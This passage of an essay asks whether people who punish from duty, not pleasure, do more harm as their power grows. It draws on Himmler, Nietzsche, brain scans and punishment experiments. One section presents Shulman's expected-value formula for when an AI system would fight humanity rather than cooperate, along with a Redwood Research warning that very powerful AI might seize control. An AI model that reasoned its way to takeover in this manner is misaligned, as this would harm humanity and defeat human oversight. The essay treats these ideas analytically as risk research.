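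None of this was retribution. The National WWII Museum's *The Exterminationist Mindset* calls it the secret and systematic extermination of an entire people. Himmler justified it as defence against a people who, he claimed, wanted to destroy the Germans, and he compared the victims to a bacillus, which nobody thinks deserves punishment. Two days later he told Nazi party leaders that he had the children killed too so that they would not grow up to take revenge. The case is therefore evidence about killing from a supposed duty, which Bentham feared, and only indirectly about making the guilty suffer.

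It is also weak evidence about what the killers felt. Himmler was addressing accomplices, and he had good reason to tell them that they were honourable men doing a dreadful job. Most cruel guards never faced a court, and Himmler let Täubner out early in 1945. Even people with nothing to hide may misjudge themselves. In laboratory games, how retributive people say they are has poorly predicted whether they punish when it can't deter anyone. The speech and the trials show that an organization of murderers could tell duty from enjoyment and wanted credit for acting from duty, but not how many of its men did so.

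### Nietzsche's creditor

Friedrich Nietzsche thought that the feeling of duty grew out of pleasure in cruelty. In *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887), he traces the idea of guilt to the idea of debt. Under early law, he says, a debtor who could not pay had to let his creditor hurt him, sometimes by cutting off a part of his body. Nietzsche argues that this satisfied the creditor, who did not get his money back, because hurting a helpless person was so great a pleasure that it counted as repayment. Punishment gave the creditor "a claim on cruelty", and when the authorities took over punishment, he could still enjoy watching.

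Nietzsche adds that a desire for revenge doesn't explain the creditor's satisfaction, because it raises the same question of why another person's suffering should satisfy anyone. He thinks modern people may still enjoy cruelty but give the pleasure nobler names, so that even a scrupulous conscience suspects nothing. He extends this suspicion to Kant, whose islanders must execute their last murderer without hatred, and writes that the categorical imperative "reeks of cruelty".

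Nietzsche admits that his history is conjecture. Even if it is right, it doesn't show that a judge today enjoys passing sentence, because, as Nietzsche himself insists, a thing's origin is entirely different from its present use, and people keep putting old institutions to new purposes. He also says that the law gradually trains people, including victims, to judge a deed impersonally. A judge with that training would be acting from a motive other than the creditor's pleasure.

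A judge cannot remove the suspicion that he enjoys punishing by denying it, since Nietzsche expects even a judge who enjoys it to deny it sincerely. Removing the suspicion takes evidence that does not depend on what punishers say about themselves.

### Scanners, puppets and a heavy door

Brain scans seem to offer such evidence. In another Zurich experiment, de Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues (*The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment*, 2004) scanned men who were deciding how to punish a cheat. Each man could give his 10 units of money to a partner, and the researchers quadrupled the amount he gave. The partner, who already had 10 units of his own, then had 50 and could return half or keep everything. If the partner kept everything, the man had a minute to decide on a fine.

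The researchers analysed 14 men. All of them fined the cheat when it cost them nothing, and 12 did so when they had to pay. The caudate nucleus, a part of the brain that helps to process rewards, was more active with real fines than with symbolic ones. Eleven men imposed the largest possible fine when it was free, so the size of that fine can't explain the differences among them. Among these eleven, those with the most caudate activity also spent the most when fining cost them money. The researchers conclude that the activity reflects how much satisfaction a man expects from punishing.

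These men had lost their own money, so they were taking revenge. But *Beyond revenge* (2011) reports that reward regions are also active when third parties punish, and that third parties differ from victims only in degree.

Children and chimpanzees will make an effort to see punishment. In *Preschool children and chimpanzees incur costs to watch punishment of antisocial others* (2018), Mendes, Steinbeis and colleagues had one person feed a chimpanzee and another tease it by offering food and pulling it away. Later a third person seemed to beat one of them with a stick, and the beating moved out of sight. The chimpanzee had to open a heavy sliding door to keep watching. Of 16 chimpanzees, eight opened it to see the teaser being beaten and three to see the feeder being beaten.

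Children aged four to six watched one puppet give back their favourite toys and another keep them. A third puppet then hit each puppet with a stick. The children could spend tokens, each worth a sticker, to keep the curtain open and go on watching. Only the six-year-olds spent more to watch the mean puppet being hit than the kind one. They also mixed smiles with frowns more often while the mean puppet was being hit.

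Nietzsche guessed that apes might share his maxim about the pleasures of cruelty, but the chimpanzee results support this less than they seem to. When 14 chimpanzees saw one person feed another chimpanzee and a second person tease it, they made no more effort to see the teaser beaten than the feeder. They cared about wrongs to themselves, which again suggests revenge. The children, too, had lost their own toys. Both groups may also have wanted to watch without enjoying the pain. In *Vengeance is sweet and expensive*, a news release from the Max Planck institute MPI CBS in Leipzig, Steinbeis says that the researchers cannot be sure that the children or the chimpanzees felt spite.

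*Non-Sadistic Pleasure from Pain?* provides the most direct evidence linking sadism and punishment. In the study, 604 people completed a questionnaire on everyday sadism and then read about wrongdoers in pain. Those who scored higher on sadism reported more pleasure. The researchers suspected that some people claim this pleasure to look moral, so they told half the participants that moral people enjoy another's pain more than others do, and the other half that moral people enjoy it less. Sadism was linked to pleasure in both groups.

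### What the pleasure is about

A reward signal in the brain does not have to mean that a punisher enjoys causing pain. The caudate nucleus also responds when people win money, and it may respond whenever people get what they want. De Quervain and colleagues mention two possible sources of satisfaction. Punishers may feel good because they think justice is being done, or they may be relieved that the cheat will not end up much richer than they are.

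Their experiment also included a round in which a random device, not the partner, decided that the partner would keep the money. Only 3 of the 14 men fined him in that round, the fines were small, and caudate activity was low. Most of the men therefore did not punish a partner who was not to blame, as we would expect of people who punish for a reason, whereas the sadistic students in Chester's experiments often hurt innocent people too.

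The scans cannot show whether the men would have punished without the satisfaction, and the experiments on injustice and on rejection supported opposite conclusions. Chester suggests treating habitually violent people with naltrexone, a drug that can block pleasure, though researchers have hardly tested this. The drug could also be used to test the argument, because if third parties who took it still fined cheats as heavily as before, pleasure could not be their motive.

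The study of 604 people shows that sadists enjoy seeing wrongdoers in pain, but most people who punish may do so for other reasons. Everyone in the study's stories had done wrong, so it also can't show whether their guilt affected the sadists' pleasure.

The link is also weak from the punishers' side. In the six-country survey, sadism had a correlation of 0.25 with wanting to create a hell. If both traits follow bell curves, about 58 of every 100 people in the more sadistic half would also be in the half keener on creating a hell, compared with 50 if the traits were unrelated. One survey question measures a wish only roughly, so the true correlation may be stronger, but even at 0.4 the figure would be only about 63.

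People also judge the two motives differently. Dyduch-Hazar and Gollwitzer asked 986 Polish students to judge someone whose romantic partner had betrayed them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students' condemnation averaged 3.66 if the victim took revenge and 2.20 if not. They condemned an avenger somewhat more for feeling good about it, but condemned a victim who had not taken revenge less for feeling good, so they disliked pleasure in the revenge rather than pleasure in general. This effect accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in judgments, compared with about 23 per cent for whether the victim took revenge.

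Everybody can draw a distinction and still be wrong, so the fact that people tell the two motives apart can't prove that they are separate in the punisher. Outward signs of enjoyment can also mislead. In the same experiments, participants judged avengers who looked pleased to be more competent than those who looked unhappy, so a guard who laughs while he beats a prisoner may be trying to impress the other guards. A guard who keeps a straight face may be enjoying himself.

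### Sadists with permission

The experiments only partly separate the motives, and a persecution can mix them thoroughly. A man who likes to hurt people normally has to contend with shame and the police. If his government tells him that certain prisoners deserve to suffer, he can hurt them freely and still think well of himself. His leaders benefit too, because he volunteers for work they need done but most of their supporters would find sickening.

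Täubner may have been such a man. The judges who condemned his cruelty also found that he had acted from genuine hatred of Jews, and they counted this in his favour. He could not have said how much of what he did came from conviction and how much from enjoyment, and perhaps there was no definite answer.

In a mixed case like this, the rarity of sadists does little to limit the harm. If 7 per cent of adults have a mild taste for cruelty, a town with 10,000 adults has 700 such people, and a nearby prison camp might need 50 guards. Boredom does little to limit the harm either. A guard whose pleasure has faded may stay because he believes in the work, and new prisoners may restore some of the novelty. If he leaves, the commandant can replace him with another of the 700.

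The premise that people can punish from duty without pleasure still holds, but in a weaker form, because some of the persistence that looks like duty in a group of punishers will come from enjoyment or a wish to be admired. The group would punish less if those rewards disappeared.

The premise that many people feel the duty is more doubtful, because the witnesses in Miami condemned the taker but mostly kept their money. But when a cause attracts sadists, most people only have to approve or look away, and leave the punishing to those who enjoy it. A widespread belief in desert could be enough for that, even if it is too weak to make most people punish anyone themselves.

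Sadists may also add to the suffering that counts as deserved, because a guard who enjoys punishing people has a motive to find new offences. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

The conclusion is the hardest part to keep in its original form, because it treats harm done from duty and harm done for pleasure as separate. In a camp where the guards act from both motives, nobody can tell how much of the harm comes from each. And if sadists keep getting victims they can hurt without shame, because those victims are believed to deserve punishment, the harm done for pleasure need not level off. It can rise along with the punishment that permits it.

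## Would more power lead to more punishment?

A commandant with one camp and fifty guards can do only so much harm, whatever his motive. According to the argument, his motive matters more when he has ten camps, or a thousand, because only harm done from duty can keep growing. Extra power gives him more resources and usually makes each punishment easier and safer for him, but it doesn't lead him to punish more if he already has as much punishment as he wants.

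### Preferences that a little can satisfy

A preference is *satiable* if a modest amount of resources can satisfy it almost completely. It is *insatiable* if more resources always help, however much its holder already has. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AI systems that might be able to defeat humanity but could not be sure of it. He argues that whether such a system attacks depends on how much it expects to get from cooperating, compared with winning or losing a fight. As a formula, it fights if

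*p* × value of victory + (1 − *p*) × value of defeat > value of cooperation

where *p* is its chance of winning.

Suppose an AI system has a one-half chance of winning a war against humanity, the winner takes everything and the loser gets nothing, and humanity offers 1 per cent of its resources in return for peace. If 1 per cent is all the system wants, peace is worth 1 to it and war only 0.5, so it accepts. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, peace is worth 0.01 and war is still worth 0.5, so it fights. It would refuse any offer of less than half. Shulman therefore suggests that, if people can't make AI systems reliably safe, they could at least build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy.

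Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a similar proposal, but warns that AI systems vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control, even if their wishes were easy to satisfy. One possible reason, under the formula, is that a system certain of victory does slightly better by fighting, even if cooperation would leave it 99 per cent satisfied. The same reasoning applies to a human ruler with modest wishes, who is easy to live with only while he has something to lose.

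*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites Shulman to support the broader claim that moral preferences in general seem to take more resources to satisfy than selfish ones. A selfish person would presumably be happy with a galaxy or two, and a frugal one with a single solar system. But a classical utilitarian, who wants as much total happiness as possible, sees every empty galaxy as a waste because happy people could live there. Althaus and colleagues add that this is not wrong in itself, and that caring about scale is arguably part of genuine moral concern.

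The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets one of the most scope-sensitive moral theories against a contented egoist. Much of ordinary morality is less scope-sensitive. A man who believes in keeping promises tries to keep his own, not to maximize the number kept in the galaxy. Someone who gives twenty pounds to a famine appeal seldom gives forty on learning that twice as many people are hungry. Some selfish wishes also have no limit, such as the wish of two neighbours each to be richer than the other. At most, moral preferences *tend* to be more scope-sensitive than selfish ones, and the wish to punish can be limited or unlimited. Kant's islanders are finished once they have executed their last murderer, while a retributivist who would let one offender go in order to punish two has more to do whenever there are more offenders.

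Althaus and colleagues think that fanatics are especially likely to care about scale. They point to Hitler's plan for a thousand-year Reich, the communist vision of world revolution and the global caliphate that ISIS wanted. These are ambitions to rule rather than to punish, but someone who conquers more countries can also punish more of the people he considers guilty.

### Three rulers with a thousand times more

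An example with invented numbers shows that the effect of more power depends greatly on what a ruler wants. Three rulers each start with enough resources to inflict ten years of imprisonment in total. Their resources then grow a thousandfold, so each can inflict 10,000 years.

One ruler is a sadist whose enjoyment levels off as he inflicts more years of imprisonment. Inflicting *n* years gives him 100 × *n* / (*n* + 100) points of enjoyment, so he gets about 9 points from 10 years and 50 from 100 years, but never reaches 100. Other pleasures give him 0.04 points for the price of one year's imprisonment. The first year he inflicts gives him almost a full point. After 400 years, another would give him only about 0.04, so he starts spending his money on other pleasures instead.

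The other two rulers punish from duty and enjoy none of it. Both start with a list of 50 people who they believe deserve a year of punishment each. One never changes his list. The other finds more guilty people as his reach grows, so he always thinks the guilty deserve five years of punishment for every year he can inflict.

The table shows how many years each ruler inflicts and, in brackets, how far he has got what he wants.

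| Years he can afford | Sadist | Punisher with a fixed list | Punisher with a growing list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 (9%) | 10 (20%) | 10 (20%) |
| 100 | 100 (50%) | 50 (100%) | 100 (20%) |
| 1,000 | 400 (80%) | 50 (100%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| 10,000 | 400 (80%) | 50 (100%) | 10,000 (20%) |

The punisher with a fixed list is fully satisfied once his resources have grown fivefold. The sadist ends up doing eight times as much harm as that punisher. Only the punisher whose list grows does a thousand times more harm with a thousand times more power. Both punishers act from duty without pleasure, so the absence of pleasure can't explain the difference between them.

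If the ruler kept lengthening penalties as he grew richer, this would have the same effect as a longer list. But under an eternal sentence, the suffering grows for as long as the ruler and his successors stay in power, even if they never get richer, because a prisoner costs about the same to hold each year.

The sadist's limit of 400 years is less secure than it looks, because it depends on what else he could do with the money. A man who is a thousand times richer has probably already bought most of the things he likes, so another palace may mean very little to him. If his other pleasures are now worth only 0.0001 points for the price of a year's imprisonment, he will inflict 9,900 years. His enjoyment rises only from 80 points to 99, but his victims suffer almost 25 times as much. So the pleasure of cruelty can level off, as the argument claims, while the harm keeps growing, because diminishing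 returns restrain the sadist only when he must give up something he values to inflict more punishment.

### When punishing gets cheaper

Economists have measured how much punishment people buy at different prices. Anderson and Putterman (2003), in *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, had 216 students play a game in groups of three, much like the one in which students fined a free rider. Each student had ten dollars of play money, later converted into real money, and every dollar put into the common account paid each group member 60 cents.

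The students then saw what the others had contributed and could pay to destroy some of the others' earnings. The price of destroying a dollar varied at random from nothing to $1.20. They played five rounds and never met the same person twice, so nobody could profit from getting a free rider to contribute more in later rounds.

Students punished more when punishment was cheaper. At a price of $1.20, they destroyed an average of 38 cents of each other member's earnings. The average rose to 49 cents at a price of 60 cents, $1.95 at five cents, and a little over $3 when punishment was free. But 14 of the 72 students who faced the price of $1.20 gave up more than they took away, so some people will evidently pay a high price to punish.

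The free rounds are the most useful for an argument about power, because a student could wipe out everything another player had earned, about $15 on average, without paying anything. Students punished in only 56 per cent of these cases, and on average they took about a fifth of what they could have. The amount also depended on the offence. The researchers' model predicts a loss of $3.26 for someone who had contributed $2 less than the average of the other two, and $4.58 for someone who had contributed $4 less. Most students seem to have had some idea of how much punishment was enough.

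Anderson and Putterman used statistics to sort the students into three groups. They found that 31 per cent hardly ever punished, while 47 per cent punished according to the price and the offence. The remaining 22 per cent punished heavily and took little notice of what the other player had contributed, except when punishment was free. Almost a quarter of all punishments fell on a player who had contributed the most in the group, or had tied for the most. If one of these students became a dictator, how much they punished would depend a great deal on which group they came from.

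Power also makes people richer, and Carpenter (2006), in *The demand for punishment*, tested whether people with more money buy more punishment. He had 72 students play a similar game for 15 rounds in groups of four, in which each could see and punish only one other member. The price of removing one unit of someone's earnings rose from a quarter of a unit to four units, or fell from four to a quarter. A 1 per cent rise in price reduced punishment by about 0.8 per cent, after allowing for how much each player had contributed. Students with higher earnings bought slightly less punishment, though the difference could have been due to chance. However, earning more in a laboratory game is very different from becoming a thousand times richer, so this is weak evidence about how people with great wealth would behave.

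The players who behaved most as if they had a duty were those who contributed a lot and punished people who did not. Carpenter calls them principled cooperators, and they made up 31 per cent of his students. They seemed to care less about the price of punishing than did the free riders who punished other free riders, although the evidence for this is fairly weak. They also went on punishing when it did not make free riders contribute more, which supports the claim that a duty can survive discouragement. But people who care little about the price will also not punish much more when it falls, so what makes them persist may also keep their punishments from growing.

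Carpenter's figure is a poor guide to rulers who give up almost nothing to punish. If every 1 per cent change in price had the effect he measured, a thousandfold fall in price would multiply punishment by more than 200. In Anderson and Putterman's game, punishment only about doubled when the price fell from ten cents to zero, a proportionally larger fall.

In the free rounds, each student could punish only two people and could not look for more. The experiment therefore suggests that the severity of punishment levels off when punishing is free, but it didn't test whether the number of people punished does too. The free rider had also cost the others money, so some of the punishment was revenge. A better test would let players search the records of as many strangers as they liked and punish any of them for free. If most players stopped after a few, a punisher's list of targets would seem less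 likely to keep growing.

### A tyrant who loses interest

The main counterargument to the comparison is that a powerful person's boredom or fatigue need not end the cruelty, because others can carry it out for him. A tyrant who likes to watch torture may have had enough after an hour, but his torturers can work in shifts. If he loses interest altogether, he may forget about the dungeon, and the prisoners will stay there until somebody orders their release.

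A man who has to perform each cruel act himself stops when he gets bored. If he has set up an institution to do it, the cruelty can continue after he loses interest. Machines could make this worse because they would not desert or feel sorry for a prisoner, as a human guard may.

A defender of the argument can reply that delegated cruelty gives a sadist little pleasure. In the experiments on noise blasts, sadistic people enjoyed themselves more when they believed they had caused real pain, so a sadist wants at least to know about the pain he causes. He may see no point in a thousand dungeons that he will never visit. This reply is fair as long as dungeons are expensive. If he could have a thousand of them just by giving an order, a faint pleasure in knowing that they exist could be enough reason to give it.

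Delegation also makes punishing easier for someone who acts from duty. Althaus and colleagues describe a long trend towards killing from a greater distance. A few thousand years ago a killer had to kill by hand, whereas the crew that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima probably could not have killed its people that way. They think powerful AI could continue this trend. A judge whose machines carried out the sentences would never see the pain that made punishers milder in the noise experiments.

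Rulers might also alter their own minds. With advanced enough technology, a sadist who had grown bored could remove his boredom or restore his original excitement every day. Nobody can do this yet, and some sadists would use the technology to stop being sadists. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* distinguishes people who would get rid of their malevolent urges if they could from people who approve of their urges and regard empathy as weakness. The ability to edit their own minds would cure the first group but could make the second group's urges permanent. Someone who punishes from duty and is ashamed of feeling pity could also remove the pity.

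So far, death has ended the cruelty of every tyrant who stayed in power, whatever his motive. Althaus and colleagues suggest that greatly extended lifespans, or whole brain emulation (running a copy of someone's mind on a computer), might let a dictator rule indefinitely, which would remove that limit.

Some people may want others to suffer even if they get no pleasure from it, much as a conservationist wants whales to exist, including whales he will never see. We can't infer from evidence that pleasure fades that such a person would stop. If he valued every year of suffering equally, he would inflict all 10,000 years in the table, and he wouldn't need to find anyone guilty first. It is hard to say how common such people are, because the studies of sadism mostly measured enjoyment. But if one of them came to power, he would be at least as dangerous as the punisher with the growing list.

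Even if such people are rare, one of them could still become a dictator. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in a 2020 essay on malevolent actors that people with traits such as sadism and psychopathy could do lasting damage to humanity's future if they gained power, particularly with advanced technology. Surveys of the public are also a poor guide to who gains power. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, most fanatics who came to power, including Lenin and Mao, did so by leading a violent coup or revolution. It suggests that fanatics and malevolent people may be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup or revolution, but that the results are far worse when they succeed.

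A malevolent leader can also exploit other people's sense of duty. Althaus and colleagues think that narcissism plausibly drives some leaders to invent an ideology or adapt an old one, which can then win them millions of devoted followers who do not recognize their malevolence. If such a leader grows bored, his followers may keep punishing people without him, because they do it from duty rather than for pleasure.

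### What could hold a powerful punisher back

Most rulers have needed soldiers, clerks and foreign support. Fanatics find it harder to win allies, because they tend to see moderates as weak or corrupt and rival fanatics as mortal enemies. This handicap doesn't always stop them. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years, and the democracies then fought alongside Stalin.

Resistance at home has a mixed record as well. Non-violent protest has brought down many governments, but not the most totalitarian ones. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, the communist regime that ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s.

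A ruler who could rely on machines would need fewer allies. Althaus and colleagues fear that a single fanatic, or a small group, could gain enormous power by controlling a superintelligent AI, even without a state behind them. Such a person would not have to persuade anyone that his victims deserved punishment. He would also have no local officials who might soften his orders, as some did in France in 1799.

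Outside powers often don't intervene against a cruel state, because intervention is costly and most states respect one another's sovereignty, usually for good reasons. North Korea has an economy of only about $30 billion, but it can threaten enough damage to keep stronger countries away. If future weapons favour defence, a weak but cruel state could be even safer from intervention. Rivals may therefore limit how much territory a punisher controls without limiting what he does there. Althaus and colleagues warn that even 1 per cent of the reachable universe would be enough room for an astronomical amount of suffering.

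Rivals could also offer the punisher something in return for stopping. Selfish people are fairly easy to bargain with over suffering. In a comment on *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus imagines that they might agree to train AI systems by slightly less efficient methods that cause much less suffering, in exchange for some of the altruists' resources. Those resources can make up for the lost efficiency, but someone who thinks the suffering is good would be giving up what he wants. Althaus expects more disputes to be about basic values as scarcity recedes, since people will have less reason to argue about jobs and prices.

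That makes a bargain harder, but not always impossible. The punisher with a fixed list would leave everyone else alone if his rivals handed over the 50 people on it. The rivals might rightly refuse, but he has at least said what would satisfy him. The punisher with a growing list would demand more people the following year.

Fanatics are likely to bargain badly. They may regard any compromise as a betrayal, and offering someone money to give up a sacred value can make him angrier. In Rai's experiments, a cash bonus made people less willing to punish, which suggests that some people dislike mixing money with justice. They might dislike being paid to spare the guilty just as much. Fanatics' threats are also easier to believe than their promises. If a man says that a heretic deserves to burn, the heretic has little reason to trust his promise to spare him.

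Paying people to want less suffering could even encourage others to want more, because someone able to change his own preferences might make himself want suffering to get a better deal. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* mentions a discussion in which the philosopher William MacAskill and the interviewer Robert Wiblin raise this danger.

Reflection keeps some people from punishing even when they get nothing in return. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler, but he insists he would never want to act on it, partly because of what he knows about the biological causes of behaviour. Someone who thought long enough about free will might decide that nobody deserves to suffer, as Althaus and colleagues believe. But Edwards and Aquinas also thought carefully about punishment, and they concluded that some of it should never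 end.

Fanatics may refuse to reflect at all. If a man believes that his holy book or his party is infallible, he will see doubt as a sin, and he may wish to be more devout rather than more open-minded. Changing his mind would also hurt. A leader who has had thousands of people tortured and executed would have to accept that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. However, Althaus and colleagues think that many fanatics are capable of reform, and they suggest that some might be persuaded to keep learning by the argument that, if their beliefs are true, more knowledge can only confirm them.

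Religious punishers face a restraint that secular ones do not, because Christianity and Islam leave the final judgment to God. Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has proposed that people should build a hell. They worry that some fanatics might try anyway, to make scripture come true. As a precedent, they cite ISIS, which spent resources holding Dabiq, a Syrian town of no strategic importance, because a prophecy named it as the site of an apocalyptic battle. They also imagine an AI system that tries so hard to please a believer that it builds a heaven and a hell without being told to.

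These possibilities are presented as speculative, and Dabiq is a weak precedent. In the prophecy, believers fight a battle, but in the texts on hell, God does the punishing. Anyone who built a hell to prove scripture right would contradict its claim that God made hell. They could still claim that God was acting through them, as persecutors often have. The texts also reserve punishment for God only after death. Medieval authorities believed that the final judgment belonged to God, and they still burned heretics.
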